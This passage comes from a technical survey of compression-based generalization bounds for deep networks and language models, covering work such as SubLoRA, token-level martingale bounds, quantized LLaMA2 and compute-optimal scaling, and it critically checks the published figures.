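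The penalty doesn't count what the network learned during pretraining on ImageNet, just as it doesn't count the information in a prior fitted on part of the sample. The 35.1% bound therefore shows only that a short description is enough to adapt the pretrained network to CIFAR-10.

### Random labels have no short description

A code fixed in advance almost never gives a short description to a network that has memorized random labels. Only $2^k - 1$ strings of bits are shorter than $k$ bits, so fewer than $2^k$ hypotheses can have codes that short. Each hypothesis gives one of the $2^m$ possible binary labellings of $m$ inputs. If the labels are coin flips, the probability that at least one of these hypotheses matches all of them is therefore less than $2^{k-m}$. With 1,000 labels and codes shorter than 900 bits, this probability is less than $2^{-100}$, or about one in $10^{30}$.

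Allowing some mistakes does not help much. A hypothesis that must match only 90% of 1,000 labels is compatible with at most about $2^{469}$ labellings, so the probability that some hypothesis with a code shorter than 400 bits does this well is still below $2^{-131}$.

For CIFAR-10, listing the 50,000 labels takes about 166,000 bits, or 20.3 KB. Lotfi and colleagues compressed the true labels to 8.6 KB by sending a compressed network and then using its predicted probabilities to encode the labels. Almost no random labelling can be compressed this much. When they shuffled the labels, their error bounds were 100% for every subspace dimension they tried. The network could not fit the shuffled labels with few dimensions, and once it had enough to fit them, describing it took more bits than listing the labels.

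Zhou and colleagues prove a related result for training procedures that overfit. If a network makes far fewer errors on its training images than on new ones, its errors help reveal which images it trained on. The network must therefore carry information about its sample, and they show that the average amount grows in proportion to the number of examples. They also trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 with different fractions of the labels randomized. Even with completely random labels, they could prune half the weights with almost no loss of training accuracy, so being able to delete many weights is weak evidence of a short description. When they pruned more than half, accuracy fell faster the more labels were random.

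### The bound covers the compressed network

The main objection to these results is that they don't apply to the networks people use. Arora and colleagues point out that their theorem covers the compressed network $g$, not the original $f$. Zhou and colleagues' bound is for a pruned and quantized network with noise added to its weights. Lotfi and colleagues depart further from normal practice by training their networks in a random subspace from the start. Their best CIFAR-10 bound also comes from a narrow network with only slightly more weights than training images, because wider versions had looser bounds.

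Close agreement on the training images is not enough to extend the guarantee. A network could match its compressed version on every training image and still behave differently on new ones. For the 0–1 loss,

$$R(f) \le R(g) + \Pr[f(x) \ne g(x)],$$

where the probability is over new images. Someone with fresh images could estimate the last term, even without labels, but the training images alone do not reveal it. One exception is a compression that provably changes the output very little on every possible input. Arora and colleagues use this approach to rederive an earlier bound for the original network, but the proof has to allow for the worst possible amplification of errors at each layer. That brings back the product of spectral norms, which makes the bound vacuous.

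Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura (2019), in *Compression Based Bound for Non-Compressed Network*, offer a more general way back to the original network. They split its generalization gap into two parts:

$$R(f) - \hat R(f) = \underbrace{\big[R(g) - \hat R(g)\big]}_{\text{gap of the compressed network}} + \underbrace{\big[(R(f)-R(g)) - (\hat R(f)-\hat R(g))\big]}_{\text{gap of the difference}}.$$

The complexity of the small class containing $g$ limits the first bracket. To bound the second, they show that networks $f$ and $g$ with similar outputs on the sample probably also have similar outputs on new data, up to a correction that depends on the classes of possible original and compressed networks. They then need to consider only pairs of networks with similar outputs, whose difference in loss can vary little between the sample and the population. The complexity of such a restricted set is called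 local Rademacher complexity. The resulting bound multiplies the compression error by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, whereas earlier bounds for the compressed network include the error in full.

The proof of this extension requires bounded outputs and a loss that changes smoothly with the network's output, which rules out the 0–1 loss. Both classes of networks must be fixed before seeing the data, or the bound must grow to account for the choice. If the class of original networks includes every setting of the weights, the correction can again depend on the total number of weights. To avoid this, Suzuki and colleagues assume that the singular values of each weight matrix fall off quickly, so that a matrix of low rank approximates it well. Under this assumption, their bound grows with the square root of the number of units instead of the number of weights. For comparison, a layer connecting 1,000 units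 to 1,000 others has a million weights. But the theorem contains a constant whose value the proof does not give, so it describes how the error scales and cannot certify a percentage for any particular network.

In *Compression Implies Generalization*, Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2021) use a simpler framework to extend Arora and colleagues' bounds to the original, uncompressed network. The framework also yields short proofs of the strongest known bounds for support vector machines and boosting. But Arora and colleagues' bounds are vacuous, and extending them to the original network does not make them informative. Suzuki and colleagues note that Zhou and colleagues' bound covers only the quantized network, and that it is not obvious how to convert it into a bound for the original.

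## How were the bounds extended to language models?

The Occam bound requires independent examples, a loss with a finite range and a model with a short description. Ordinary language models meet none of these requirements because each token depends on the tokens before it, the log loss has no upper limit, and even a small model has more than 100 million weights. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues worked around all three problems and published the first nonvacuous bounds for pretrained language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*.

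### Documents as examples

Neighbouring tokens are strongly related, but two web pages picked at random usually have little to do with each other. Lotfi and colleagues therefore treat a whole document as one example. A model's loss on a document $X$ of $L$ tokens is its average loss per token in bits, known as bits per dimension (BPD):

$$\mathrm{BPD}(h,X) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log_2 p_h(x_i\mid x_{<i}),$$

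where $x_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$. Every document has equal weight, so a token in a short document matters more than one in a long document.

They trained and evaluated their models on OpenWebText, a public collection of about 8 million web pages with 9 billion tokens. The bound covers new documents from the same source if the pages in the collection were drawn from it independently. The pages are only roughly independent, because the web contains many near-copies and many pages from the same sites.

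They also used chunks of 1,024 tokens as examples. Chunks from the same document are related, so they drew chunks at random from the finished dataset to make the draws independent. The guarantee then covers only chunks of that dataset, not new text. The best bound was 12.09 bits, almost the same as with documents. However, anyone who has the dataset can bound the average over its chunks more simply, without compression, by scoring a fresh random sample of them after training.

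### Making the log loss finite

Prediction smoothing puts a ceiling on the log loss by mixing the model's probabilities $p_\theta$ with a uniform distribution over the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$p_h(x_i\mid x_{<i}) = (1-\alpha)\,p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i}) + \frac{\alpha}{V}.$$

The loss is now largest when $p_\theta = 0$, where it equals $\log_2(V/\alpha)$. It is smallest when $p_\theta = 1$. Subtracting the smallest value from the largest gives the range

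$$\Delta = \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{(1-\alpha)V}{\alpha}\right),$$

which multiplies the whole penalty in the Occam bound.

Lotfi and colleagues used the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The range is then 28.9 bits at $\alpha = 0.0001$, 18.8 at $\alpha = 0.1$, and 15.6 at $\alpha = 0.5$. More smoothing shrinks the penalty, but it can raise the loss on a token by up to $\log_2\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$, which is 0.15 bits at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1 bit at $\alpha = 0.5$. They try eight values of $\alpha$ after training and keep the best, and recording that choice adds three bits to the model's description.

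The BPD bound covers the smoothed model, which is unsuitable for generating text because at $\alpha = 0.1$ about one token in ten would come from the uniform distribution. Bounds on the top-1 error, the fraction of tokens for which the model's first choice is wrong, apply to the unsmoothed model too. That loss already lies between 0 and 1, and smoothing doesn't change which token the model ranks first.

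### Scoring a sample of the documents

Computing the empirical risk on all of OpenWebText would have taken three days on eight GPUs. Lotfi and colleagues instead scored $n = 10{,}000$ documents, drawn at random from the full set of $m$. With $\hat R_n(h)$ as the average loss on those documents and $s = n/(n+m)$, the bound becomes

$$R(h) \le \hat R_n(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{s\delta}}{2m}} + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{(1-s)\delta}}{2n}}.$$

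The last term comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality to the random choice of documents to score. It needs no compression penalty because this sample is drawn after the model is finished. At $\delta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, it adds 0.23 bits, and 1.2 percentage points to a bound on the top-1 error. With this sampling, the calculation takes 45 minutes on one GPU. The compression penalty still has the full $m$ in its denominator, so scoring fewer documents doesn't make it larger.

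### SubLoRA

The remaining obstacle is the length of the model's description. GPT-2 small has 124 million weights, which would take 248 million bits even at 2 bits each. With 8 million documents and $\alpha = 0.1$, the penalty would be about 62 bits per token, which is more than the loss of 15.62 bits per token from guessing uniformly at random.

Lotfi and colleagues combined the random subspaces from their work on image classifiers with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an existing fine-tuning method. LoRA keeps a weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns only an update $AB$, where $A$ has $r$ columns and $B$ has $r$ rows. For a 768 × 768 matrix and $r = 4$, the update takes 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. Lotfi and colleagues pretrained from scratch, so $W_0$ is random, and they applied LoRA only to some of the attention matrices and the final layer. For GPT-2 small at $r = 4$, that leaves about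 350,000 numbers to learn.

SubLoRA compresses these further by generating all of them from a shorter list $w$:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \mathrm{LoRA}(Pw).$$

Here $P$ is a random matrix fixed in advance. The LoRA function splits the vector $Pw$ into pairs of matrices $A$ and $B$ and multiplies each pair, so the map from $w$ to the weights is no longer linear. The vector $w$ had between 5,000 and 200,000 entries. Near the end of training they rounded the entries to 11 or 17 levels, then encoded them with arithmetic coding, as for the image classifiers.

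A list of 25,000 entries with 11 levels takes at most about 86,500 bits, or 11 KB. With 8 million documents and $\alpha = 0.1$, the penalty is about 1.15 bits per token. The table gives the published results for GPT-2 small. Each validation loss is for the model with the best BPD bound in its row.

| Training method | BPD bound | Top-1 error bound | Validation BPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 96.41% | 10.53 |
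| LoRA only | 13.09 | 100% | 11.21 |
| Random subspace only | 14.59 | 96.52% | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 100% | 4.35 |
| Guessing | 15.62 | 99.99% | – |

The SubLoRA bound of 12.12 bits per token is only 1.6 bits above the validation loss, so it is high mostly because the model predicts text badly. The ordinary model's loss is more than 6 bits per token lower, but its bound is far above the loss from random guessing. Text generated by the SubLoRA model consists mostly of common words and punctuation in no grammatical order, such as "The UK I The, are the on the the under".

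A BPD bound can be nonvacuous even if the model does not use word order. Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence and computed the bounds on the shuffled text. The top-1 bound became vacuous, but the BPD and top-100 bounds did not. A model can do better than a uniform guess over 50,257 tokens just by learning which tokens are common and which tend to occur in the same text.

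### Tokens as a martingale

The penalty shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, and OpenWebText has about 1,100 times as many tokens as documents. Treating tokens as examples would therefore make the penalty for a given description about 33 times smaller. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) found a way to do this without assuming that tokens are independent.

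Take a model $h$ fixed in advance, and let the source generate text one token at a time. Before token $i$ appears, the context $x_{<i}$ is known, and the model has some expected loss on whatever comes next. Let $Z_i$ be this expected loss minus the loss on the token that actually appears:

$$Z_i = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p_h(X_i\mid x_{<i})\,\big|\,x_{<i}\big] + \log_2 p_h(x_i\mid x_{<i}).$$

The $Z_i$ can depend on one another, but each has mean zero given everything before it, so their running total is called a martingale. One example is a gambler's net winnings in a fair game, where the stake may depend on earlier rounds but the expected gain from each round is zero.

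Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's inequality to such sums. If the loss on token $i$ has range $\Delta_i$, and $\hat\Delta^2$ is the average of the $\Delta_i^2$ over $m$ tokens, then

$$\Pr\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}Z_i > t\right] \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2mt^2}{\hat\Delta^2}\right).$$

The rest of the proof is the same as for the Occam bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model satisfies

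$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p_h(X_i\mid x_{<i})\,\big|\,x_{<i}\big] \le -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log_2 p_h(x_i\mid x_{<i}) + \hat\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

(A Freedman-type inequality, which uses the variance of the losses instead of their full range, can tighten this further.)

Lotfi and colleagues also let the amount of smoothing vary from token to token, using a small extra layer that computes $\alpha$ from the context and is trained to minimize the bound. The resulting bound is noticeably lower than with the best single $\alpha$. However, the ranges $\Delta_i$ now depend on the text, while the form of Azuma's inequality above requires them to be fixed in advance, and the published proof does not appear to address this. The problem looks easy to repair by using a version of the inequality with a free parameter and fixing a short list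 of values for it beforehand, as with $\lambda$ in Catoni's bound. This would loosen the bound only negligibly.

### Bounds for models that write fluent text

Using 9 billion tokens instead of 8 million documents as the sample lowers the penalty for a 248-million-bit description from about 62 bits per token to 1.8. A model no longer has to fit into a few kilobytes, so Lotfi and colleagues could compress it much less.

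They pretrained GPT-2 small with several kinds of structured weight matrix. The Monarch matrix, a product of two block-diagonal matrices with a fixed reordering of the coordinates between them, worked best. If each factor of a 1,024 × 1,024 Monarch matrix has 32 blocks of size 32 × 32, the matrix can be stored as 65,536 numbers instead of about a million. Adding a random subspace on top now made the bounds worse, because the bits it saved no longer lowered the bounds enough to make up for the lost accuracy.

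They also computed bounds for models that other people had trained in the ordinary way and that were only quantized afterwards. For LLaMA2, a family of models from Meta, they downloaded versions with 2, 3 or 4 bits per weight, made with QuIP#, a method that chooses the rounded weights to change each layer's outputs as little as possible on a set of calibration inputs. They compressed the files with gzip and used the resulting size in the bound. They evaluated the models on Amber, a public training set with 1.2 trillion tokens.

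| Model | Text | BPD bound | Top-1 error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, SubLoRA | OpenWebText | 10.49 | 90.4% |
| GPT-2 small, Kronecker products | OpenWebText | 8.03 | 80.8% |
| GPT-2 small, LoRA | OpenWebText | 7.85 | 78.2% |
| GPT-2 small, Monarch | OpenWebText | 7.65 | 75.9% |
| GPT-2 small, ordinary training, quantized | OpenWebText | 7.61 | 74.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B, 2 bits | Amber | 4.28 | 47.5% |
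| LLaMA2-70B, 2 bits | Amber | 6.14 | 56.2% |

(The 70B figures come from the paper's full list of results. Its main table prints 6.39 and 58.26%, which match the chat version of the model in the full list.)

The quantized GPT-2 small writes grammatical paragraphs, so a model no longer has to be useless to have a nonvacuous bound. The LLaMA2 figures can't be compared directly with those for GPT-2, because the two families split text into different tokens and the Amber dataset includes a lot of computer code. For LLaMA2, uniform random guessing gives a loss of 14.97 bits per token.

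The 2-bit LLaMA2-7B takes about 14 billion bits to describe. If $\alpha$ is near 0.1, the penalty is about 1.1 bits and the error from scoring only a sample of tokens is about 0.2, so measured loss makes up the remaining 2.9 bits or so of the bound. For the 70B model, the penalty alone is about 3.6 bits. The larger model therefore has a looser bound even though it predicts text better. Whether bounds generally improve with model size depends on how the length of the model's description grows.

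All of these guarantees are for compressed models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that the LLaMA2 bounds apply to the 2-bit versions and may not hold for the original pretrained models. This limitation matters less than it did for SubLoRA because people run quantized models, but 2 bits per weight is unusually low and typically lowers accuracy somewhat.

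### Comparison with Markov chains

A bound of 7.6 bits is hard to interpret by itself. Lotfi and colleagues compared it with bounds for Markov chains, which predict the next token from the last $k$ tokens by counting what followed them in the training text. A chain with $k = 0$ uses only the frequency of each token. The researchers also trained versions of GPT-2 small with only the last $k$ tokens as input. All figures are token-level BPD bounds on OpenWebText.

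| Tokens of context | Quantized GPT-2 small | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 11.1 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 22.4 |
| 1,024 | 7.6 | – |

The best Markov chain is almost 3 bits worse than the full GPT-2, so GPT-2's bound must reflect more than the frequencies of single tokens and pairs. However, the chains are a weak baseline at higher orders, because Lotfi and colleagues trained them on only a million tokens and handled unseen sequences by mixing in a uniform distribution. Practical Markov models fall back on a shorter context when they have not seen the longer one, which makes them much better at $k = 2$ and $k = 4$.

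They interpret the comparison as evidence that transformers capture long-range correlations well. Their results support this only weakly, because GPT-2's bound is already 7.9 bits with four tokens of context and falls by only 0.3 bits with up to 1,024.

The table also shows how little the SubLoRA bounds certify. SubLoRA's token-level bound of 10.49 bits is the same as that of a chain that looks at one previous token. In the document-level experiment, the SubLoRA model had a validation loss of 10.53 bits. A chain that ignores context altogether has a bound of 11.3 and therefore an even lower measured loss. (The comparison is approximate, since the first loss is an average over documents and the second over tokens.)

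### The guarantee covers only contexts in the sample

The left-hand side of the token-level bound is an average over the $m$ contexts in the evaluation text, not the population risk. Each term measures how well the model would predict the next token if the source generated it again. If the sample contains "The meeting will take place on", the bound covers other ways that sentence could continue, but not sentences outside the sample. Lotfi and colleagues state this limit clearly. The document-level bound does not have it, because it covers new documents and the contexts in them.

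For some sources, the two quantities are very different. Suppose every document has a unique title, each title is randomly assigned one of 65,536 sets of 16 tokens, and the rest of the document is 1,000 tokens drawn at random from that set. A model could store the set number for each of 8 million training titles, using about 19 bits per title including an index, and look up an arbitrary set for any new title. With $\alpha = 0.1$, its loss on the training text is about 4.2 bits and the penalty is about 1.5, so its token-level bound is about 5.7 bits. On a new document its loss would be about 19 bits, which is worse than guessing. The token-level theorem still holds, because the model does predict well after the contexts in the sample. A document-level bound would be vacuous, with a penalty of about 48 bits.

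Natural language differs because new pages mostly reuse the vocabulary, grammar and facts of old ones. The ordinary GPT-2 small has a loss of 4.35 bits on documents it was not trained on, which is direct evidence that it handles new contexts. The token-level theorem does not provide this evidence.

Lotfi and colleagues defend the bounded quantity partly on the grounds that the next token is usually uncertain, so a model can't do well on resampled tokens just by memorizing the ones it saw. They used LLaMA2-7B as a stand-in for the true source and computed the entropy of its predictions after contexts from Amber. The entropy is often high, especially at the start of a text, and it is about as high after 768 tokens as after 128. This shows that the bound is more informative than the training loss, but not that good predictions carry over to new contexts. In the example with titles, the next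 token has an entropy of 4 bits at every position, and the model still fails on every new title.

They also argue that the bounded quantity correlates with performance on other tasks. They again used LLaMA2-7B to resample next tokens after Amber contexts, and measured the loss of four GPT-2 models, with between 117 million and 1.5 billion weights, on these tokens. Across the four models, this loss had a 97.9% correlation with average accuracy on standard language benchmarks and a 99.1% correlation with average perplexity, another measure of prediction loss. But there are only four models, and all three measures improve steadily with model size, so strong correlations were inevitable. GPT-2 was also trained on a different collection of web pages, so most of the Amber contexts were probably new to it. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether success on contexts a model has seen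 predicts success on contexts it hasn't.

The conference version of the paper makes a stronger claim, that the bounds themselves have correlations of 98.9% with downstream perplexity and 99.4% with downstream error for GPT-2 small, medium and large. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own tables, where the BPD bounds rise from 7.61 to 8.50 to 10.47 as the models get larger, while the benchmark scores improve. Both correlations calculated from those tables are about −0.9, so the better models have looser bounds. Either the claimed figures come from different bounds than the ones Lotfi and colleagues list, or they leave out the minus sign.

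An experiment on memorization provides a better argument. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on number sequences generated by short formulas, and separately on random sequences of the same numbers. As they quantized the networks more coarsely, accuracy fell much faster on the random sequences than on the formula-generated ones. A model like the one in the title example has to store many arbitrary facts, and this experiment suggests that heavy quantization would damage those facts first. A heavily quantized model that still predicts well is therefore more likely to be using patterns that also hold in new text. The evidence is limited, though, because the experiment measured only training accuracy on 984 short sequences per condition.

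In some applications, it does no harm that the bounds cover only seen contexts. Biologists who design antibodies, for example, often start from a known amino-acid sequence and ask a model which changes to make, so the contexts of interest are the known sequences. For a 94-million-weight model trained on antibody sequences, Lotfi and colleagues obtained a bound of 1.62 bits, compared with 4.86 bits for random guessing among 29 tokens.

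### Why not use a hold-out bound?

Nobody outside Meta knows exactly which texts LLaMA2 was trained on. Lotfi and colleagues note that their bounds are valid anyway, because the theorem doesn't require the model to have been trained on the evaluation text. They are right, but if LLaMA2 wasn't trained on any of Amber, the compression penalty is unnecessary. The model would then not depend on the evaluation text, so Azuma's inequality for a single model would be enough. In the appendix, they suggest treating the rest of the training data as the source of a data-dependent prior. If LLaMA2 was trained only on other text, that prior could put all its weight on LLaMA2, and the penalty would disappear.

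The penalty is needed if the training data and Amber overlap, which is likely. Amber draws on Wikipedia, GitHub, arXiv and large crawls of the web, and it includes RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the training data for the first LLaMA models. Since the overlap is unknown, the penalty is included as a precaution. It is about 1.1 bits per token for LLaMA2-7B and about 3.6 for LLaMA2-70B.

An easier way to get a guarantee would be to collect 10,000 documents written after the model's release, which cannot have been in its training data, and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the average loss per document. This adds about 0.2 bits to the measured loss, whatever the model's size. It works for the original model without quantization, although the log loss still needs smoothing. If the documents are independent draws from some source, the guarantee also covers new documents from that source, including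 contexts that never occurred in the sample. This hold-out bound is tighter than the compression bound and applies to more text.

The hold-out bound does not relate the model's performance to its compressed size. Lotfi and colleagues say they want to understand why language models don't overfit their training data, so they need a bound computed from that data. The GPT-2 models they trained on OpenWebText suit this aim, but the LLaMA2 results suit it less well because nobody knows how much of the evaluation text was in LLaMA2's training data.

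Combining compression with held-out data can also give a bound for an uncompressed model. *Bound to Disagree* starts from a compressed model with its own guarantee, then measures how often the original model disagrees with it on fresh examples. These examples need no labels when the bound is on classification error. The paper applies the method to a GPT-2 model that classifies product reviews. For a loss such as the log loss, the method needs labelled data. In language modelling the label is the next token, so anyone with suitable fresh text could compute a hold-out bound for the original model directly.

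### Later bounds

Some recent papers give bounds for models adapted to a task, for instance by prompt optimization (*Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, 2025) or reinforcement learning (*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2026). For pretrained models without such adaptation, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal try to replace the size of the weights with a measure of the network's internal activity (*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, 2026).

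The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity in one layer of the language model as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It uses at most 64 features at a time, out of 24,576 for GPT-2 small and 16,384 for Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2 billion weights. The method then restricts the autoencoder to the pool of features that are active at least once on a calibration set. If the dictionary has $m$ features and the pool has $P$, there are $\binom{m}{P}$ possible pools, and a union bound over them gives a penalty. Adding the average difference in loss between the restricted and original models gives a bound for the original model.

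With 70,000 evaluation sequences of 32 tokens, the bound is 14.84 bits for GPT-2 small, compared with 15.62 for guessing. For Gemma-2B it is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing. Unlike the LLaMA2 bounds, these bounds apply to models with their original weights, though the predictions are still smoothed. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal argue that the larger model is easier to certify because its features are sharper. With a calibration set of only 1,000 sequences, Gemma's bound was nonvacuous at 15.42 bits, while GPT-2's rose to 20.11 bits and became vacuous.

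They acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the fixed model would give a tighter bound. Based on their figures, that bound would be at most about 7.9 bits for GPT-2 small and 7.1 bits for Gemma-2B. They prefer the longer derivation because it connects generalization to the sparsity of the features.

The numbers do not support that connection very well. The pool for GPT-2 contains 24,399 of the 24,576 features, so the restriction excludes fewer than 1% of them. The penalty of about 7 bits comes from a formula that is very loose when the pool is nearly the whole dictionary. Listing the 177 excluded features instead would take about 1,050 nats, compared with roughly 24,600 under the formula, and would cut the penalty to about 1.4 bits. No penalty is needed when the pool comes from a separate calibration set, because the restricted model is then fixed before anyone looks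 at the evaluation data.

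## Do larger language models get better bounds?

Published results conflict on whether larger language models get lower bounds. One might expect them to, since larger models usually predict new text better. In the table, the document-level rows are for GPT-2 models that Lotfi and colleagues trained with SubLoRA. The token-level rows are for ordinarily trained models that they quantized themselves or downloaded in quantized form.

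| Models | Weights | BPD bound | Top-1 error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SubLoRA, document-level | 124 million | 12.12 | 96.4% |
| | 354 million | 11.96 | 96.0% |
| | 458 million | 11.95 | 96.7% |
| | 773 million | 12.10 | 96.2% |
| | 849 million | 12.01 | 96.5% |
| GPT-2, quantized, token-level | 124 million | 7.61 | 74.8% |
| | 355 million | 8.50 | 79.2% |
| | 774 million | 10.47 | 89.5% |
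| LLaMA2, 2 bits per weight, token-level | 7 billion | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| | 13 billion | 4.52 | 47.9% |
| | 70 billion | 6.14 | 56.2% |

The document-level BPD bounds improve slightly with model size, while the token-level bounds get much worse. Most of the difference comes from how the description length changes as the model grows.

### Descriptions of constant length

All four larger SubLoRA models have lower BPD bounds than GPT-2 small, but the improvement is at most 0.17 bits and doesn't grow steadily with size. Two of the four have worse top-1 bounds than GPT-2 small, and all four have slightly worse top-100 bounds.

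Lotfi and colleagues conclude that larger models are more compressible, and that this disproves the claim that they are merely better at repeating their training data. These results are too weak to support that conclusion. The larger models all had 25,000 or 50,000 trainable parameters, whatever the size of the network, so the penalty stayed about the same. The experiment tests whether a small random subspace of a larger network contains a better language model, and it seems to contain a slightly better one. This provides little evidence about ordinary large models, which learn far more than SubLoRA models do.

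The larger models might have done better with more tuning. The researchers tried six subspace dimensions, two LoRA ranks and three learning rates for GPT-2 small, but only two dimensions, one rank and one learning rate for the others.

They also compared models by the total number of bits needed to send the model and then the training text encoded with it. Much larger models did better on this measure, although smaller ones consistently had better bounds on classification error. OpenWebText has 9 billion tokens, so predicting each one 0.1 bits better saves 900 million bits, thousands of times the length of a SubLoRA description. The total therefore depends almost entirely on how well the model fits the text, while the length of the description has a much larger effect on the bound than on the total.

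### Descriptions that grow with every weight

Quantization gives each weight a fixed number of bits, so ten times as many weights make the description ten times as long. For the 2-bit versions of LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-70B, evaluated on Amber's 1.2 trillion tokens, the square-root factors in the penalty are

$$\sqrt{\frac{14\times10^{9}\,\ln 2}{2\times 1.2\times10^{12}}}\approx 0.06 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{140\times10^{9}\,\ln 2}{2\times 1.2\times10^{12}}}\approx 0.20.$$

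At $\alpha = 0.1$ the loss has a range of about 18 bits, which gives the penalties of about 1.1 and 3.6 bits mentioned earlier. The larger model predicts the text about 0.6 bits better, but its penalty is 2.5 bits higher.

Storing the weights more precisely makes the difference larger. At 4 bits per weight, the bound is 4.49 for LLaMA2-7B and 7.33 for LLaMA2-70B. For the smaller models, the bound depends more on file size than on the number of weights. LLaMA2-13B at 2 bits per weight takes 26 billion bits and has a bound of 4.52, while LLaMA2-7B at 4 bits per weight takes 28 billion bits and has a bound of 4.49.

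This trend is not evidence that larger models overfit more. The calculation counts 2 bits for every weight, even if training stored much less information in it. It also uses the same evaluation text for every model, which leaves about 170 tokens per weight for the 7B model but only 17 for the 70B model.

### Letting the data grow with the model

Developers usually train larger models on more data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied how to divide a fixed computing budget between the number of weights $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$. They found that the loss approximately follows a scaling law,

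$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $E$ is the unpredictability of the text itself and the other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations. Because the exponents $a$ and $\beta$ are similar, the loss for a given budget is lowest when $N$ and $D$ grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per weight. Researchers call this compute-optimal training. Many developers use more tokens per weight than this because smaller models are cheaper to run, and that makes the bounds tighter.

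Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, calculated token-level bounds for models with this ratio of training tokens to weights. Keeping the ratio fixed is enough to stop the penalty from growing with model size. With 20 tokens per weight, 3 bits per weight and GPT-2's vocabulary, the penalty from Azuma's inequality is about 4.3 bits per token (3.0 nats, the unit they use) for a model of any size. The bound then falls as models get larger because the training loss falls. They also reduced the penalty with a new inequality.

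### Using the variation in the losses

David Freedman's 1975 inequality, unlike Azuma's, uses the variance of the losses, but that variance depends on the unknown source of the text. Finzi and colleagues replace it with a quantity they can calculate from the data.

Let $X_k$ be a fixed model's loss on token $k$, and let $m_k$ be the expected loss given the tokens before it. Let $Y_k$ be a guess at $X_k$ that uses only those earlier tokens. Finzi and colleagues use the loss the model would have on average if the next token came from its own predictions. With $v(x) = x - \ln(1+x)$ and a small positive number $t$, define

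$$M_k = e^{\,t(m_k-X_k)-v(t(Y_k-X_k))} = \big(1+t(Y_k-X_k)\big)\,e^{-t(Y_k-m_k)}.$$

Given the earlier tokens, the first factor on the right has an average of $1+t(Y_k-m_k)$. This is at most $e^{t(Y_k-m_k)}$, so $M_k$ has an average of at most 1. The product of all the $M_k$ therefore has an expected value of at most 1 as well, and by Markov's inequality it exceeds $1/\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Taking logarithms gives, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$,

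$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}(m_k-X_k) \le \frac{1}{t}\left[\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{D}+\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}v\big(t(Y_k-X_k)\big)\right].$$

For small $x$, $v(x)$ is about $x^2/2$, so the last term measures how much the losses differ from the guesses. The proof requires that the loss never exceed the guess by more than a known amount $\Delta$, and that $t$ be less than $1/\Delta$. Finzi and colleagues try about 1,000 values of $t$, dividing the failure probability among them, and then use a prior to divide it among models, as in the Occam bound.

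The resulting penalty is $\Delta C + S\sqrt{C}$, where $C$ is essentially the model's description length in nats divided by the number of tokens, and $S$ is the loss variation. If the model predicts its own losses accurately, $S$ is small and the penalty is nearly proportional to $C$ instead of $\sqrt{C}$. This helps because $C$ is well below 1 for these models. The kl form of the Occam bound has a similar advantage for classifiers that make few errors.

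### The four terms of the bound

The log loss still needs smoothing to keep $\Delta$ finite. Finzi and colleagues set the amount with a formula, about $C/(1+C)$, and add its cost to the bound. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the average expected loss of the smoothed, quantized model is then at most

$$\hat R + C\ln V + S\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + \text{quantization gap},$$

where $\hat R$ is the original model's training loss and the quantization gap is how much rounding the weights raises it. As with the earlier token-level bounds, the guarantee covers new continuations of the contexts in the training text, not new contexts.

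Their worked example has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 3 bits per weight and 20 training tokens per weight. The complexity is then $3\ln 2/20 \approx 0.10$, which they round to 1/9.

| Term | Example value (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Complexity times $\ln V$ | 1.22 |
| Loss variation | 0.03 |
| Smoothing cost | 0.47 |
| Quantization gap | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.8 |

A training loss of 2 nats would give a bound of about 3.8 nats, compared with 11 for guessing. $S$ is about 0.1 in this example, which is lower than the values they measured. Their fitted curve gives an $S$ of about 0.39 for a model with a billion weights. Using that value would raise the second row to about 0.12 but barely change the total.

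### Results for the Pythia models

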